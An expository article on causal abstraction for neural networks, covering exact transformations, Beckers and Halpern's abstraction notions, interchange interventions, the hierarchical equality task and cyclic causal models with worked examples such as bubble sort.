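# Causal Abstraction for Neural Networks: Cyclic Models, Interventionals and Bijective Translation

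## Causal models, interventions and abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction gives conditions under which a simple causal model faithfully describes a detailed one. Physicists rely on this kind of relation whenever they reason about the temperature and pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. Researchers have applied the theory to weather patterns, brains, batteries, epidemics and artificial neural networks.

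Neural networks are unusual because their detailed model is never in doubt, since anyone with the weights can compute every activation. But people lack a description they can understand, such as "the network first checks whether these two inputs are equal", and a reason to think the description is true of the network rather than merely plausible. Mechanistic interpretability is the search for such descriptions, and causal abstraction is one attempt to define precisely what makes them correct.

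### Variables, mechanisms and hard interventions

A causal model consists of a set of variables with their possible values, and one mechanism for each variable. A mechanism is a function that gives the variable's value from the values of the variables in the model. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, use the example of a room with two light bulbs. Without the random noise in their version, it looks like this. B₁ and B₂ record whether each bulb is shining, L records whether the room is light, and all three take the value 0 or 1:

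- B₁ = 1
- B₂ = 0
- L = B₁ OR B₂

A total setting gives one value to every variable, for example (B₁, B₂, L) = (1, 0, 1). This setting satisfies all three mechanisms, so it is a solution of the model. The total setting (1, 0, 0) is not a solution, because it violates the mechanism of L. A partial setting gives values to only some variables, such as B₁ = 0.

A hard intervention replaces the mechanisms of chosen variables with constants and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. For example, removing the first bulb fixes B₁ at 0. The mechanism of L still applies, and the new solution is (0, 0, 0). If the bulb is left in place and L is forced to 0 instead, the solution is (1, 0, 0), meaning the room is dark although the first bulb is still shining. L responds to the bulbs but not vice versa, and this asymmetry distinguishes a causal model from a table of correlations.

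In the bulb model, an intervention produces a single total setting. In a probabilistic model, each mechanism also takes a random input from outside the model, so an intervention produces a probability distribution over total settings. A model can also come with a list of allowed interventions. In Rubenstein and colleagues' room, nobody can reach the light switch but anyone can remove a bulb, so "fix B₁ at 0" is on the list and "fix B₁ at 1" is not.

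### When two models describe the same system

Doctors once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. Some diet experiments found that raising it increased the risk, and others found the opposite. In Rubenstein and colleagues' retelling, the results conflicted because total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which affect the risk in opposite directions. Suppose, for illustration, that risk = LDL − HDL. A diet that adds one unit of either LDL or HDL raises the total by 1, but the added LDL raises the risk by 1 while the added HDL lowers it by 1. No mechanism that takes only the total as its input can produce both effects, so the simple model is wrong even though total cholesterol is a well-defined function of LDL and HDL.

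Abstraction works better in the bulb example. Let S be the number of bulbs that shine (0, 1 or 2) and let L′ be 1 whenever S is at least 1. Fixing both bulbs at 1 in the detailed model gives (1, 1, 1), which translates to S = 2, L′ = 1. Fixing S at 2 in the simple model gives the same outcome. When S = 1, it doesn't matter which bulb is on, because the room is light either way.

Rubenstein and colleagues turn this check into a definition. They use two maps: τ translates total settings of the low-level (detailed) model into total settings of the high-level (simple) model, and ω translates low-level interventions into high-level ones. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model when

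$$\tau\big(P_{\text{low}}^{\,\mathrm{do}(i)}\big) \;=\; P_{\text{high}}^{\,\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))} \qquad \text{for every allowed low-level intervention } i.$$

Here P with the superscript do(i) is the distribution over total settings after intervention i. The formula means that intervening on the low-level model and then translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the high-level model.

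The map ω must meet two conditions. First, every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart, since otherwise the high-level model would contain interventions that nobody could carry out in the real system. Second, ω must preserve order: if one low-level intervention extends another, by fixing the same values and some more, then its translation must extend the other's translation. The equation alone does not guarantee this. Suppose X₁ = 1, X₂ is random, and the high-level variable Y₁ is the sum X₁ + X₂. Fixing X₂ at 0 makes the sum 1, so ω can send this intervention to "fix Y₁ at 1". Fixing X₁ at 0 as well makes the sum 0, so ω can send the pair to "fix Y₁ at 0". Both translations satisfy the equation, but they contradict each other even though the second low-level intervention extends the first.

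Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the definition covers three common modelling practices: dropping variables, replacing groups of variables by their averages, and replacing a process in time by its equilibrium. Averaging works in linear models if every micro-variable has the same total effect. For instance, if Z₁ = 2W₁ + W₂ and Z₂ = W₁ + 2W₂, the mean of the Zs is always three times the mean of the Ws, whatever the individual values of W₁ and W₂.

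### How Beckers and Halpern narrowed the definition

Any abstraction ignores differences between the two models, ideally only inessential ones. Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* that exact transformation ignores far too much. They develop a series of stricter definitions, most of them motivated by a pair of models that the previous definition wrongly accepts.

The first pair relies on a choice of probabilities. Any two causal models, however unrelated, can be made exact transformations of each other. Each is given a random input that takes one particular value with probability 1, so it has a single outcome. The only intervention allowed is the empty one, which changes nothing, and τ maps everything to the other model's outcome. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a milder version of the problem, in which τ shuffles values that happen to be equally probable.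 The equation still holds, though the shuffle has no causal meaning. Beckers and Halpern respond with *uniform transformation*, which requires the equation to be satisfiable for every distribution over the low-level model's random inputs, so a modeller can no longer hide a difference by choosing a convenient distribution.

That still leaves ω free. Consider two models with binary variables X₁ and X₂. In the first, X₂ copies X₁. In the second, each variable gets its value from its own outside input, and there is no causal link between them. Suppose the only allowed interventions are fixing X₁ in the first model and fixing both variables at the same value in the second. Each of these interventions produces (0, 0) or (1, 1). If τ is the identity and ω pairs fixing X₁ at 0 with fixing both variables at 0, and likewise for 1, then each model is a uniform transformation of the other.

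Beckers and Halpern solve this problem by computing ω from τ. They collect all total low-level settings that agree with the values an intervention fixes, then translate them with τ. If the result is exactly the set of high-level settings that agree with some partial setting, the intervention's counterpart is to fix that partial setting. Otherwise, the intervention has no counterpart. In the bulb example, fixing both bulbs at 1 leaves (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which translate to every high-level setting with S = 2, so the counterpart is to fix S at 2. Fixing only B₁ at 1 leaves S at either 1 or 2, so it has no counterpart.

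A uniform transformation still allows the "high-level" model to be the more detailed of the two. For example, we can add a switch to any model so that its mechanisms work as before when the switch is on and do something arbitrary when it is off. If τ only produces settings with the switch on, the larger model counts as a uniform transformation of the original. Beckers and Halpern therefore also require τ to reach every high-level setting. They call a relation that meets both requirements a *τ-abstraction*.

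The next step, *strong abstraction*, requires every possible high-level intervention to have a low-level counterpart, which excludes some reasonable models. One describes a grid of 100 × 100 pixels by the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The two halves share the 2,500 pixels of the upper-left quarter, so fixing the upper count at 5,000 prevents the left count from being set below 2,500. Another describes a falling object by its kinetic energy ½mv² and its potential energy 9.81mh, which both depend on mass. Beckers and Halpern regard these models as sensible abstractions as long as the interventions are restricted, for example to fixing both counts together.

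The last notion is *constructive abstraction*, a strong abstraction in which τ has a particular form. The modeller sorts the low-level variables into disjoint groups, one for each high-level variable and one to ignore, and each high-level value depends only on the values in its own group. The bulb model is an example, with {B₁, B₂} as the group for S and {L} as the group for L′. Beckers and Halpern expect this notion to come up most often in practice. They also conjecture, without proof, that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under minor technical conditions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) connects strong abstraction with partitions of the low-level variables, which may support the conjecture, but it works in its own framework, so the result may not carry over to Beckers and Halpern's definitions.

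### Three assumptions and what networks do to them

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) keep the idea of an exact transformation but drop probability, since a trained network is usually a deterministic function of its input. More importantly, they drop three assumptions of the classical theory.

Beckers and Halpern assume that no variable influences itself through a chain of others, but they say in a footnote that this only simplifies the exposition. Their results only require a unique solution for each outside input, and Rubenstein and colleagues allow cycles under nearly the same condition. An ordinary feed-forward network meets this condition because activity only flows forward through its layers, but its high-level model can contain cycles. Suppose four neurons are connected in a row, A → B → C → D, and the natural description has one variable for {A, C} and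 another for {B, D}. The second variable depends on the first because B depends on A, and the first depends on the second because C depends on B. Cycles also appear when a model describes a process by its end state and omits the steps, as in Rubenstein and colleagues' equilibrium models. Models with cycles can have no solution or several, so a general theory needs to work with the whole set of solutions.

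**Interventions fix values.** A hard intervention on a neuron wipes out everything the neuron was carrying. That is harmless if each neuron carries one thing, and often it doesn't. Suppose a network represents two quantities, a and b, in two neurons:

- N₁ = a + b
- N₂ = a − b

With a = 0 and b = 3, the neurons hold 3 and −3. To find out what the network does with a, an experimenter wants to set a to 1 and leave b unchanged, which means moving the neurons to 4 and −2. Fixing only N₁ at 4 changes both variables, giving a = 0.5 and b = 3.5. Fixing the neurons at 4 and −2 works for this input but not when b = 5, where the right values are 6 and −4. No pair of constants works for every input, because the correct values depend on what the neurons would have held without the intervention.

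**Each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables.** The same two neurons violate this condition, because recovering a takes both N₁ and N₂, as does recovering b, and separate groups cannot share a neuron. Putting both neurons into one group, with the pair (a, b) as the value of a single high-level variable, gives a valid constructive abstraction, but it doesn't show whether the network treats a and b separately. The pixel counts and the two energies also depended on shared low-level variables, but in those examples one can restrict the interventions. Geiger and colleagues argue that overlap is typical in networks, pointing to the features that current methods extract, which are directions or subspaces in activation space, each spread over neurons that also serve other features.

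### From interchange interventions to the 2025 theory

The work on networks began with an experiment more than a theory. In papers from 2020 and 2021, Geiger and colleagues used *interchange interventions*, which run a model on one input, the base, while setting chosen variables to the values they have on another input, the source. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that some group of neurons stores the sum of the first two. The base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, copying the state of those neurons from the source run into the base run should give (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. Without the intervention, the base gives 6 and the source gives 15.

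*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applies the method to networks trained on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The high-level model is a small algorithm from natural logic, a system for reasoning directly on the words of a sentence. A pair of examples counts as a success when the intervention on the network and the matching intervention on the algorithm give the same result. The paper focuses on pairs where the intervention changes the output, because an intervention that changes nothing is weak evidence about what the targeted neurons do.

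The classical definitions already fitted experiments of this sort, at least when the neurons formed a separate group. The first version of *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, January 2023) set out a general deterministic theory that allows models with cycles. In that version, an intervention is still a partial setting, so it can only fix values, and the two levels have to agree only where the low-level model has a solution after the intervention. Meanwhile, researchers had moved on to features spread over many neurons, which a method called distributed alignment search looks for in rotated coordinates.

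The version published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in May 2025, after a revision the previous December, extends the theory to cover that practice. It adds the interventional, a map from old mechanisms to new ones. This makes "set a to 1 and keep b" a single well-defined operation on N₁ and N₂. The operation computes the values both neurons would have had without the intervention, takes half their difference as b, and sets N₁ to 1 + b and N₂ to 1 − b.

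## Neural networks as deterministic causal models

A trained network already has all the parts of a causal model. The activations are the variables, and the computation that produces each activation is its mechanism. The weights are part of the mechanisms, not variables, so editing a weight changes how one activation responds to others.

### A network with five variables

Take a small network that computes the absolute difference of two numbers. It uses the function ReLU, which returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

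- X₁ = 0
- X₂ = 0
- H₁ = ReLU(X₁ − X₂)
- H₂ = ReLU(X₂ − X₁)
- O = H₁ + H₂

The two zeros are placeholders. Every variable needs a mechanism, including the inputs, so Geiger and colleagues give each input variable a constant and supply the actual input by a hard intervention. Running the network on (5, 3) means fixing X₁ at 5 and X₂ at 3, which gives the solution (5, 3, 2, 0, 2). Feeding a network an input and overwriting one of its neurons are therefore the same kind of operation, applied to different variables. Also fixing H₂ at 4 changes the solution to (5, 3, 2, 4, 6). No input alone produces this state, because H₁ and H₂ are never both positive in an ordinary run, but the mechanism of O still computes an output from it.

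A causal model's graph is derived from its mechanisms, not included in the model's definition. Each mechanism takes a total setting as input (here all five values, including the variable's own). Y is a parent of X if, for some setting of the other variables, changing Y alone changes the output of X's mechanism. H₁ is a parent of O because, with H₂ held at 0, changing H₁ from 0 to 2 changes O from 0 to 2. X₁ is not a parent of O because it influences O only through H₁ and H₂.

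This test covers every possible setting, including those that never occur in an ordinary run. Suppose the last mechanism were O = H₁ × H₂. Then O would be 0 on every input, so ordinary runs would not reveal that it depends on H₁ and H₂. But H₁ = 2 and H₂ = 4 give 8, while H₁ = 0 and H₂ = 4 give 0, so H₁ is a parent of O, and so is H₂ by the same argument. A unit's parents also depend on the range of values its inputs can take. If X only takes values from 0 to 9, a unit that computes ReLU(X − 10) is always 0 and X is not its parent. Interventions change the graph too, since fixing H₁ removes the arrows into it from X₁ and X₂.

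A model is acyclic if following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. Feed-forward networks are acyclic, and the usual layer-by-layer computation finds the solution. Recurrent networks that settle into an equilibrium need the cyclic models of the next section.

### Transformers and the choice of grain

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, keeps one vector, called the residual vector, for each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer adds to this vector the outputs of its attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and then the output of a small feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on one position at a time.

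A natural causal model has one variable R(l, t) for the residual vector after layer l at position t, with l = 0 for the vector that enters the first layer. If the transformer reads from left to right, the mechanisms have the form

$$R(l,t) = f_l\big(R(l-1,1),\, \ldots,\, R(l-1,t)\big).$$

The parents of a residual vector are the vectors one layer below, at its own position and all earlier positions. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers. On a ten-token prompt, it has 13 × 10 = 130 residual variables, plus ten for the input tokens and one for the prediction after the last token. On a twenty-token prompt, it has 260 residual variables, so strictly speaking the transformer is a family of causal models, one for each prompt length.

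An arrow in the graph, such as the one from position 3 to position 10, means that a direct influence is possible, even if no head attends to position 3 on a particular prompt. The network computes its attention weights from the residual vectors, so a head that ignores position 3 on one prompt may attend to it when those vectors have different values. Finding out which influences matter for a given prompt requires interventions.

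The same transformer can have very different graphs. Each residual vector in this GPT-2 holds 768 numbers, and each layer has 12 heads, which gives the following counts for ten tokens, leaving out the token and prediction variables:

| Choice of variables | Number of variables | Parents of one variable in layer 10, position 10 |
|---|---:|---|
| Whole residual vectors | 130 | 10 vectors from layer 9 |
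| Single numbers (neurons) in those vectors | 99,840 | 7,680 numbers from layer 9 |
| Initial vectors, head outputs and MLP outputs | 1,570 | 1,180, for a head: the initial vectors and everything layers 1 to 9 added |

The last row has no variables for the residual vectors after each layer. A head in layer 10 takes as input the running total at each position, which is the sum of the initial vector and the outputs of 12 heads and one MLP from each of nine layers, so it has 118 parents per position. A head in layer 2 is therefore a direct cause of a head in layer 10. If the residual vectors are also variables, the same influence passes through them and the direct arrow disappears. Both graphs are correct, because a direct cause is one with no other variable of the model in between.

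The grain also determines how much a hard intervention replaces. Fixing R(5, 3) replaces everything the network has accumulated at position 3 by layer 5. Fixing the output of one head replaces only that head's contribution to the total. Fixing a single number is even more precise, but it rarely isolates anything meaningful if the network spreads its features over many neurons, as in the earlier example with a + b and a − b.

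Researchers choose how finely to divide the network based on the hypothesis they are testing. In Stanford NLP's *Introduction to pyvene*, a guide to a software library for such interventions, the user specifies a layer and a type of component. One example reads the attention weights of all 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2. Geiger and colleagues don't favour any particular unit. They think the usefulness of a decomposition is a hypothesis that experiments can refute. They also allow units that are not components, such as directions in activation space.

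### Interchange interventions

The formal definition of an interchange intervention allows several sources at once, each with its own set of variables whose values are copied into the base run. The sets must not overlap or include input variables. The result is an ordinary hard intervention whose constants come from other runs.

Suppose we run the five-variable network on the source input (1, 5) and copy the value of H₂ into a run on the base input (5, 3). The source run gives H₂ = 4, so the base run now gives O = 2 + 4 = 6. This is the state that no input alone can produce. Each copied value occurs on some input, but the resulting combination of values may not occur on any. Interchange interventions therefore reduce the risk of putting a network into an unnatural state but do not eliminate it.

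### The hierarchical equality task

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the whole procedure with the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is True if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and False otherwise. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. This algorithm's causal model has seven variables: the inputs X₁ to X₄, the intermediate variables Y₁ (whether X₁ = X₂) and Y₂ (whether X₃ = X₄), and the output Z (whether Y₁ = Y₂).

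The base input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) and the source input (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle) both have the answer False. In the base, Y₁ is True and Y₂ is False, and in the source these values are reversed. Copying Y₂ from the source into the base makes both intermediate variables True, so the output becomes True. This is a demanding test for a network because neither input produces True on its own.

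Stanford NLP's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, the notebook that accompanies the paper, copies the other intermediate variable. If letters stand for objects, the base is BBCD and the source is ABCC. Copying the first comparison from the source into the base makes both comparisons False, so the output is again True.

### A network built by hand

Geiger and colleagues then set the weights of a network by hand so that it carries out this algorithm. They represent each shape as a pair of numbers: (0.012, −0.301) for the pentagon, (−0.812, 0.456) for the square and (0.682, 0.333) for the triangle. Eight input neurons hold the four objects, here called a, b, c and d.

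The first hidden layer has eight neurons. Four of them apply ReLU to a₁ − b₁, a₂ − b₂, b₁ − a₁ and b₂ − a₂, and the other four do the same for c and d. The sum of the first four is p = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂|, which is 0 exactly when the first pair is equal. The sum of the other four, q, measures the difference in the second pair. The next layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, and the two output neurons are

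$$O_{\text{True}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p-q| - (1-\varepsilon)(p+q)\big), \qquad O_{\text{False}} = 0,$$

where ε is a small positive number. According to the paper, the network's answer is True if O_True is larger than O_False, and False otherwise. There are three cases to check:

- If both pairs are equal, p and q are 0, so O_True is 0.
- If only the first pair is equal, p is 0 and O_True is q − (1 − ε)q = εq, which is positive. The case where only the second pair is equal is similar.
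- If both pairs are unequal, the expression inside the ReLU is ε(p + q) minus twice the smaller of p and q. For small ε this is negative, so O_True is 0.

So O_True is positive exactly when the correct answer is False, and the network as published gets every input wrong. With these shapes, and with ε between 0 and about 0.89, the network is right on every input if a positive first output is read as False and anything else as True. Swapping the names of the two outputs isn't enough, because the output now called True would always be 0 and never the larger of the two, so the network would always answer False. Geiger and colleagues report that the code in their notebook confirms the match with the algorithm, so the mistake is probably in the published rule for reading the outputs and not in the design.

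The network also illustrates how mechanisms determine a graph. The paper describes it as fully connected, which would mean 144 arrows among its 26 neurons. (The text mentions 24 neurons in the hidden layers, but the formulas use only 16.) Most of the weights are 0, and a zero weight creates no dependence, so only 44 arrows remain. Four neurons in the second hidden layer have no arrows, and O_False has no parents.

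### Matching the network to the algorithm

The alignment assigns two input neurons to each of X₁ to X₄. It assigns the first four neurons of the first hidden layer to Y₁, the other four to Y₂, and the two output neurons to Z. It leaves the second hidden layer unassigned.

Geiger and colleagues use the algorithm to determine which states of the first four neurons mean Y₁ = True. If an input puts the neurons in some state, that state means whatever value Y₁ has in the algorithm on the same input. Four zeros mean True because they occur only when the first pair is equal. States that no input produces have no meaning and are left out of the test.

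This method can fail even without an intervention on a hidden neuron. Suppose the group for Y₁ contained only the neurons for a₁ − b₁ and a₂ − b₂. For the pair (pentagon, triangle), these differences are −0.670 and −0.634, so both neurons are 0, as they are for an equal pair. The same state would have to represent both True and False, so the alignment would not give an abstraction.

With all four neurons in the group, the earlier intervention works. Let ε = 0.1. On the base, the four neurons for Y₂ are 1.494, 0, 0 and 0.123, and the first output is 0.162, so the answer is False. On the source, all four are 0, but the first pair is unequal, so the first output is 0.158 and the answer is also False. Copying the four zeros into the base run makes the whole first hidden layer 0, so the first output becomes 0 and the answer changes to True, as in the algorithm.

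One successful interchange intervention doesn't establish the abstraction. Geiger and colleagues count 3⁴ = 81 inputs, (3⁴)² = 6,561 interchange interventions with a single source for either Y₁ or Y₂, and (3⁴)³ = 531,441 with two sources, one for each intermediate variable. Many of these are the same intervention under different descriptions, because the neurons for Y₁ and those for Y₂ each have only seven states, one for equal pairs and six for the ordered pairs of different shapes. For each base input, an experimenter can leave each group alone or put it into one of its seven states, which gives 81 × 8 × 8 = 5,184 distinct interventions. These correspond to only 81 × 3 × 3 = 729 interventions in the algorithm, since Y₁ and Y₂ have two values each.

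This network is small enough to check completely. Trained networks usually have too many inputs and internal states for that, so researchers test a sample, as in the later experiments on this task.

### What is lost without probability

Causal models without probability suit deterministic networks and keep interchange interventions simple, because an experimenter can repeat any run exactly. If a network had hidden random inputs, an experimenter asking what would have happened in a particular base run would have to keep that run's randomness fixed or infer it from the outcome. When a system does use randomness, as when a language model samples its next word, a modeller can treat the random numbers as additional inputs and keep the mechanisms deterministic.

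The drawback is that the theory can't distinguish common cases from rare ones. When shapes are drawn at random from a set of three, the correct answer is True on 45 of the 81 possible inputs. With a set of a hundred, most pairs are unequal, and the correct answer is True about 98% of the time. A network that always answers True therefore does poorly on the first version of the task and almost perfectly on the second. Under the exact condition, the algorithm is not a valid description of this network in either version, nor of a network that follows the algorithm on every input except one. A probabilistic high-level model could treat such an exception as noise.

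Geiger and colleagues reintroduce probability in their definition of approximate transformation. The researcher chooses a distribution over interventions, a measure of how similar two outcomes are, and a statistic, such as the average, for summarising the results. The causal models remain deterministic, but the score depends on which interventions the researcher expects to matter, so the same network and algorithm can get very different scores under different distributions.

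## Models with cycles and what replaces a unique solution

An acyclic model has exactly one solution, before and after any hard intervention, because one can compute its variables in order, parents first. A cycle removes that order, so the 2025 theory uses a model's solution set, the set of all total settings that satisfy every mechanism.

### No solution, one solution or several

Geiger and colleagues give an example with two variables. X takes values from 0 to 9, Y is true or false, and each depends on the other:

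- X = 6 if Y is true, and 0 otherwise
- Y is true if X is at most 5, and false otherwise

If Y is true, X is 6, which makes Y false. If Y is false, X is 0, which makes Y true. None of the 20 total settings satisfies both mechanisms, so the solution set is empty. Reversing the second mechanism, so that Y is true when X is above 5, gives a model with two solutions, (6, true) and (0, false), and no basis for choosing between them.

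A hard intervention on either variable breaks the cycle. Fixing X at 3 gives the single solution (3, true) in the first model and (3, false) in the second. So a model with no solutions can still make definite predictions about interventions.

A variable can also be its own parent. For example, a neuron that feeds back into itself might satisfy h = tanh(wh + x), where x is the input and tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. With w = 0.5, the equation has one solution for every input. With w = 2 and x = 0, it has three solutions, which are 0, about 0.96 and about −0.96. Repeated updates bring the neuron close to 0.96 if it starts slightly above 0, and close to −0.96 if it starts slightly below.

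This is a problem for interchange interventions, because the source input no longer determines the value to copy. An experimenter would also have to choose a starting state. Geiger and colleagues define interchange interventions for models with inputs and outputs, such as acyclic ones, where the experimenter doesn't have to make this choice.

### Comparing sets of solutions

The consistency condition for an exact transformation now equates two sets:

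$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)\big) \;=\; \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

Here Solve(Lᵢ) is the set of solutions of the low-level model after intervention i, and τ translates each solution. If both models are acyclic, each has one solution, and the condition is the usual requirement that the low-level solution translate to the high-level one. With cycles, every low-level solution must translate to a high-level solution, and every high-level solution must be the translation of at least one low-level solution.

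The condition does not depend on how many low-level solutions translate to the same high-level one. If the high-level variable is the absolute value of h, the neuron's three solutions translate to two, 0 and 0.96. The condition also does not depend on how often a system reaches each solution or from which starting states.

The condition holds when both sets are empty, meaning that neither model has a solution under the intervention. This is weak evidence that the models match, since it is true of any two models without solutions, so we have to compare them under other interventions. Suppose we change the first X–Y model so that Y is true if X is at most 3, instead of at most 5. The new model has no solution either. But fixing X at 4 makes Y true in the original model and false in the new one, so neither is an exact transformation of the other if each variable keeps its meaning.

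The theory's first version, in Geiger, Potts and Icard's *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023), did not test interventions that leave the low-level model without a solution. For example, a low-level model with a single variable X, which can be 0 or 1, and the mechanism X = 1 − X has no solution. Under the 2023 rule, a high-level model with the mechanism X = 0 or X = 1 is a valid description of it, because the only remaining tests fix X directly. Under the 2025 rule, both high-level models fail because they have a solution where the low-level model has none.

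Which rule is better depends on what a missing solution means. The exemption is reasonable if it means that the low-level model makes no prediction. But if it means that the system never settles, a high-level model that predicts a stable state is wrong and should fail. However, the 2025 rule limits what an acyclic high-level model can describe. Such a model always has exactly one solution, so the low-level model must have at least one solution under every intervention considered, and all solutions under the same intervention must translate to the same high-level setting.

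### How merging time steps creates cycles

None of this would matter much for feed-forward networks if both levels of description were always acyclic. But merging variables can create cycles, as with the four neurons in a row, and so can a change of coordinates. Equilibrium models show how this happens when the merged variables are steps in time. Take two quantities that update in steps:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,y_t + 1, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t.$$

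The model with a separate variable for every time step is acyclic, because each value depends only on earlier ones. Starting from (0, 0), the process goes through (1, 0), (1, 0.5), (1.25, 0.5) and (1.25, 0.625), and the changes keep shrinking. To describe where the process ends up, we drop the time index, which gives x = 0.5y + 1 and y = 0.5x. Each variable is now a parent of the other. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 0.25x + 1, so the only solution is (4/3, 2/3).

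The two models also match under interventions. If we hold y at 2 at every time step, x becomes 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 and stays there. Fixing y at 2 in the cyclic model gives the same result, (2, 2).

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that this works for any linear process with a constant outside input, provided that its update is a contraction. That means there is a number c below 1 such that one update brings any two states closer together by at least the factor c:

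$$\lVert Av - Aw \rVert \le c\,\lVert v - w \rVert \quad \text{for all states } v \text{ and } w,$$

where A is the matrix of the update. In the example c is 0.5, so each step halves the distance to the equilibrium. After ten steps from (0, 0), the process is within 0.002 of (4/3, 2/3). A hard intervention can't spoil this. Once we hold a variable constant, it contributes nothing to the distance between two updated states, so the intervened process is still a contraction and still has exactly one equilibrium.

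Without the condition, a model may have no solution, or the matching process may fail to reach the solution it has. The equations x = y + 1 and y = x have no solution, and the matching process increases the values without end: (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and so on. The equations x = 2y + 1 and y = 2x have a unique solution, (−1/3, −2/3), but the process moves away from it. Starting from (0, 0), it reaches (5, 10) after four steps.

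A process that converges when left alone can still diverge under an intervention. Suppose both variables update to 1.5y − x. From (1, 0) the process goes to (−1, −1), then (−0.5, −0.5), then (−0.25, −0.25), approaching (0, 0). If x is held at 1, the update for y becomes 1.5y − 1, which takes y from 0 to −1, −2.5 and −4.75. The equation y = 1.5y − 1 has the solution y = 2, but y moves away from 2 unless it starts there. A cyclic model built from these equations would therefore predict an equilibrium that the intervened system almost never reaches.

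Rubenstein and colleagues use their theorem to explain what a cyclic model means. The mechanisms of an acyclic model can be interpreted as steps in time, each producing a value from earlier ones, but this fails when two variables are each other's parents. A cyclic model can instead be interpreted as describing the equilibrium of an acyclic process, provided the process settles quickly compared with changes in its surroundings. The equilibrium interpretation extends to non-linear processes, although the equilibrium mechanisms then usually have no explicit formula.

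### What fails with cycles, and the models that avoid it

A cyclic model can have a unique solution and lose it after an intervention. Three variables are enough:

- X = Y + Z
- Y = X
- Z = X − 1

The first two mechanisms together require Z = 0, and the third then gives X = 1, so the only solution is (1, 1, 0). Fixing Z at 0, the value it already had, removes the third mechanism, so every setting with X = Y becomes a solution. If we fix Z at 1 instead, there is no solution.

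Removing variables can fail for the same reason. In an acyclic model, we can always remove a variable by substituting its mechanism wherever the variable appears. To remove X and Y from this model, we would need to express them in terms of Z. But no values of X and Y fit Z = 1, and infinitely many fit Z = 0.

One response is to restrict the theory to models in which none of this happens. Geiger and colleagues did this for their probabilistic models in 2023, using the class of *simple* models from Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*. A cyclic probabilistic model may have no solution, or several distributions may solve it. A simple model is solved by exactly one distribution, and this remains true after any hard intervention. Removing variables from a simple model gives another simple model. Acyclic models behave this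 way, and so does the contraction with equilibrium (4/3, 2/3), but the three-variable model above does not.

Rubenstein and colleagues require only a unique solution under every intervention on the model's list. The three-variable model meets this condition if the list contains only the empty intervention and those that fix X. For instance, fixing X at 5 gives Y = 5 and Z = 4. For deterministic models, Geiger and colleagues impose no such condition in either version, which lets them describe more systems. But when a solution set has several members, the model doesn't determine which one will occur.

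### Bubble sort

Geiger and colleagues illustrate cycles with bubble sort, which goes through a list from left to right, swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats until nothing changes. Their causal model has a row of variables for each pass. Xᵢ is the entry at position i before the pass, Yᵢ is the value carried to the right after the comparison at position i, and Zᵢ is the result of that comparison. There are infinitely many rows and positions, and unused positions are blank.

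The published mechanisms don't sort the list (3, 1, 2). After the first position, Yᵢ and Zᵢ depend on each other, so the supposedly acyclic model contains loops. The mechanisms also leave behind the same number they carry forward, so the other number is lost, and they turn the last entry into a blank because it has no right-hand neighbour. Taken literally, they have two solutions for the first pass, one giving (1, 3, blank) and the other (1, blank, blank). The paper also has a shorter formula without Y and Z, but it turns (3, 1, 2) into (1, 1, 2). The 2023 version contains the same formulas.

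The errors are easy to correct. For a list of n entries, let Y₀ = X₁, and write X′ for the entries after the pass. For each position i from 1 to n − 1:

- Zᵢ is true if Yᵢ₋₁ > Xᵢ₊₁, and false otherwise
- Yᵢ = Yᵢ₋₁ if Zᵢ is true, and Xᵢ₊₁ otherwise
- X′ᵢ = Xᵢ₊₁ if Zᵢ is true, and Yᵢ₋₁ otherwise

The last entry is X′ₙ = Yₙ₋₁. Without Y and Z, the whole pass becomes

$$X'_i = \min\big(\max(X_1,\ldots,X_i),\, X_{i+1}\big) \ \text{ for } i < n, \qquad X'_n = \max(X_1,\ldots,X_n).$$

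On (3, 1, 2), the pass first compares 3 with 1, puts 1 in the first position and carries 3 forward. It then compares 3 with 2 and puts 2 in the second position and 3 in the last. The result is (1, 2, 3), and another pass changes nothing.

Geiger and colleagues simplify this model in stages. They first drop Y and Z, then merge all the later entries at each position into one variable, whose value is the history of that position. The list (3, 2, 1) is a better example because sorting it takes two passes, the first giving (2, 1, 3) and the second (1, 2, 3). The history of the first position is 2, 1, 1, …, that of the second is 1, 2, 2, …, and that of the third is 3, 3, 3, …. The merged variables form cycles because the history of the first position depends on that of the second and vice versa. Each input list still has only one solution, since the input determines the first pass, which determines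 the second, and so on.

The final stage replaces each history with the value it settles on, which gives a model that maps an unsorted list directly to a sorted one. This model is correct if all interventions are on the input list, but it fails if some are also on the histories. If we start with (3, 1, 2) and force the history of the first position to be 3, 3, 3, …, the list settles at (3, 3, 3). If we force it to be 9, 3, 3, … instead, the 9 moves to the end and the list settles at (3, 3, 9). Both interventions translate to "fix the first sorted entry at 3", so no model of the final values alone can give both results. The published model predicts (3, 2, 3), which matches neither. A contraction doesn't have this problem, because its final state doesn't depend on temporary disturbances.

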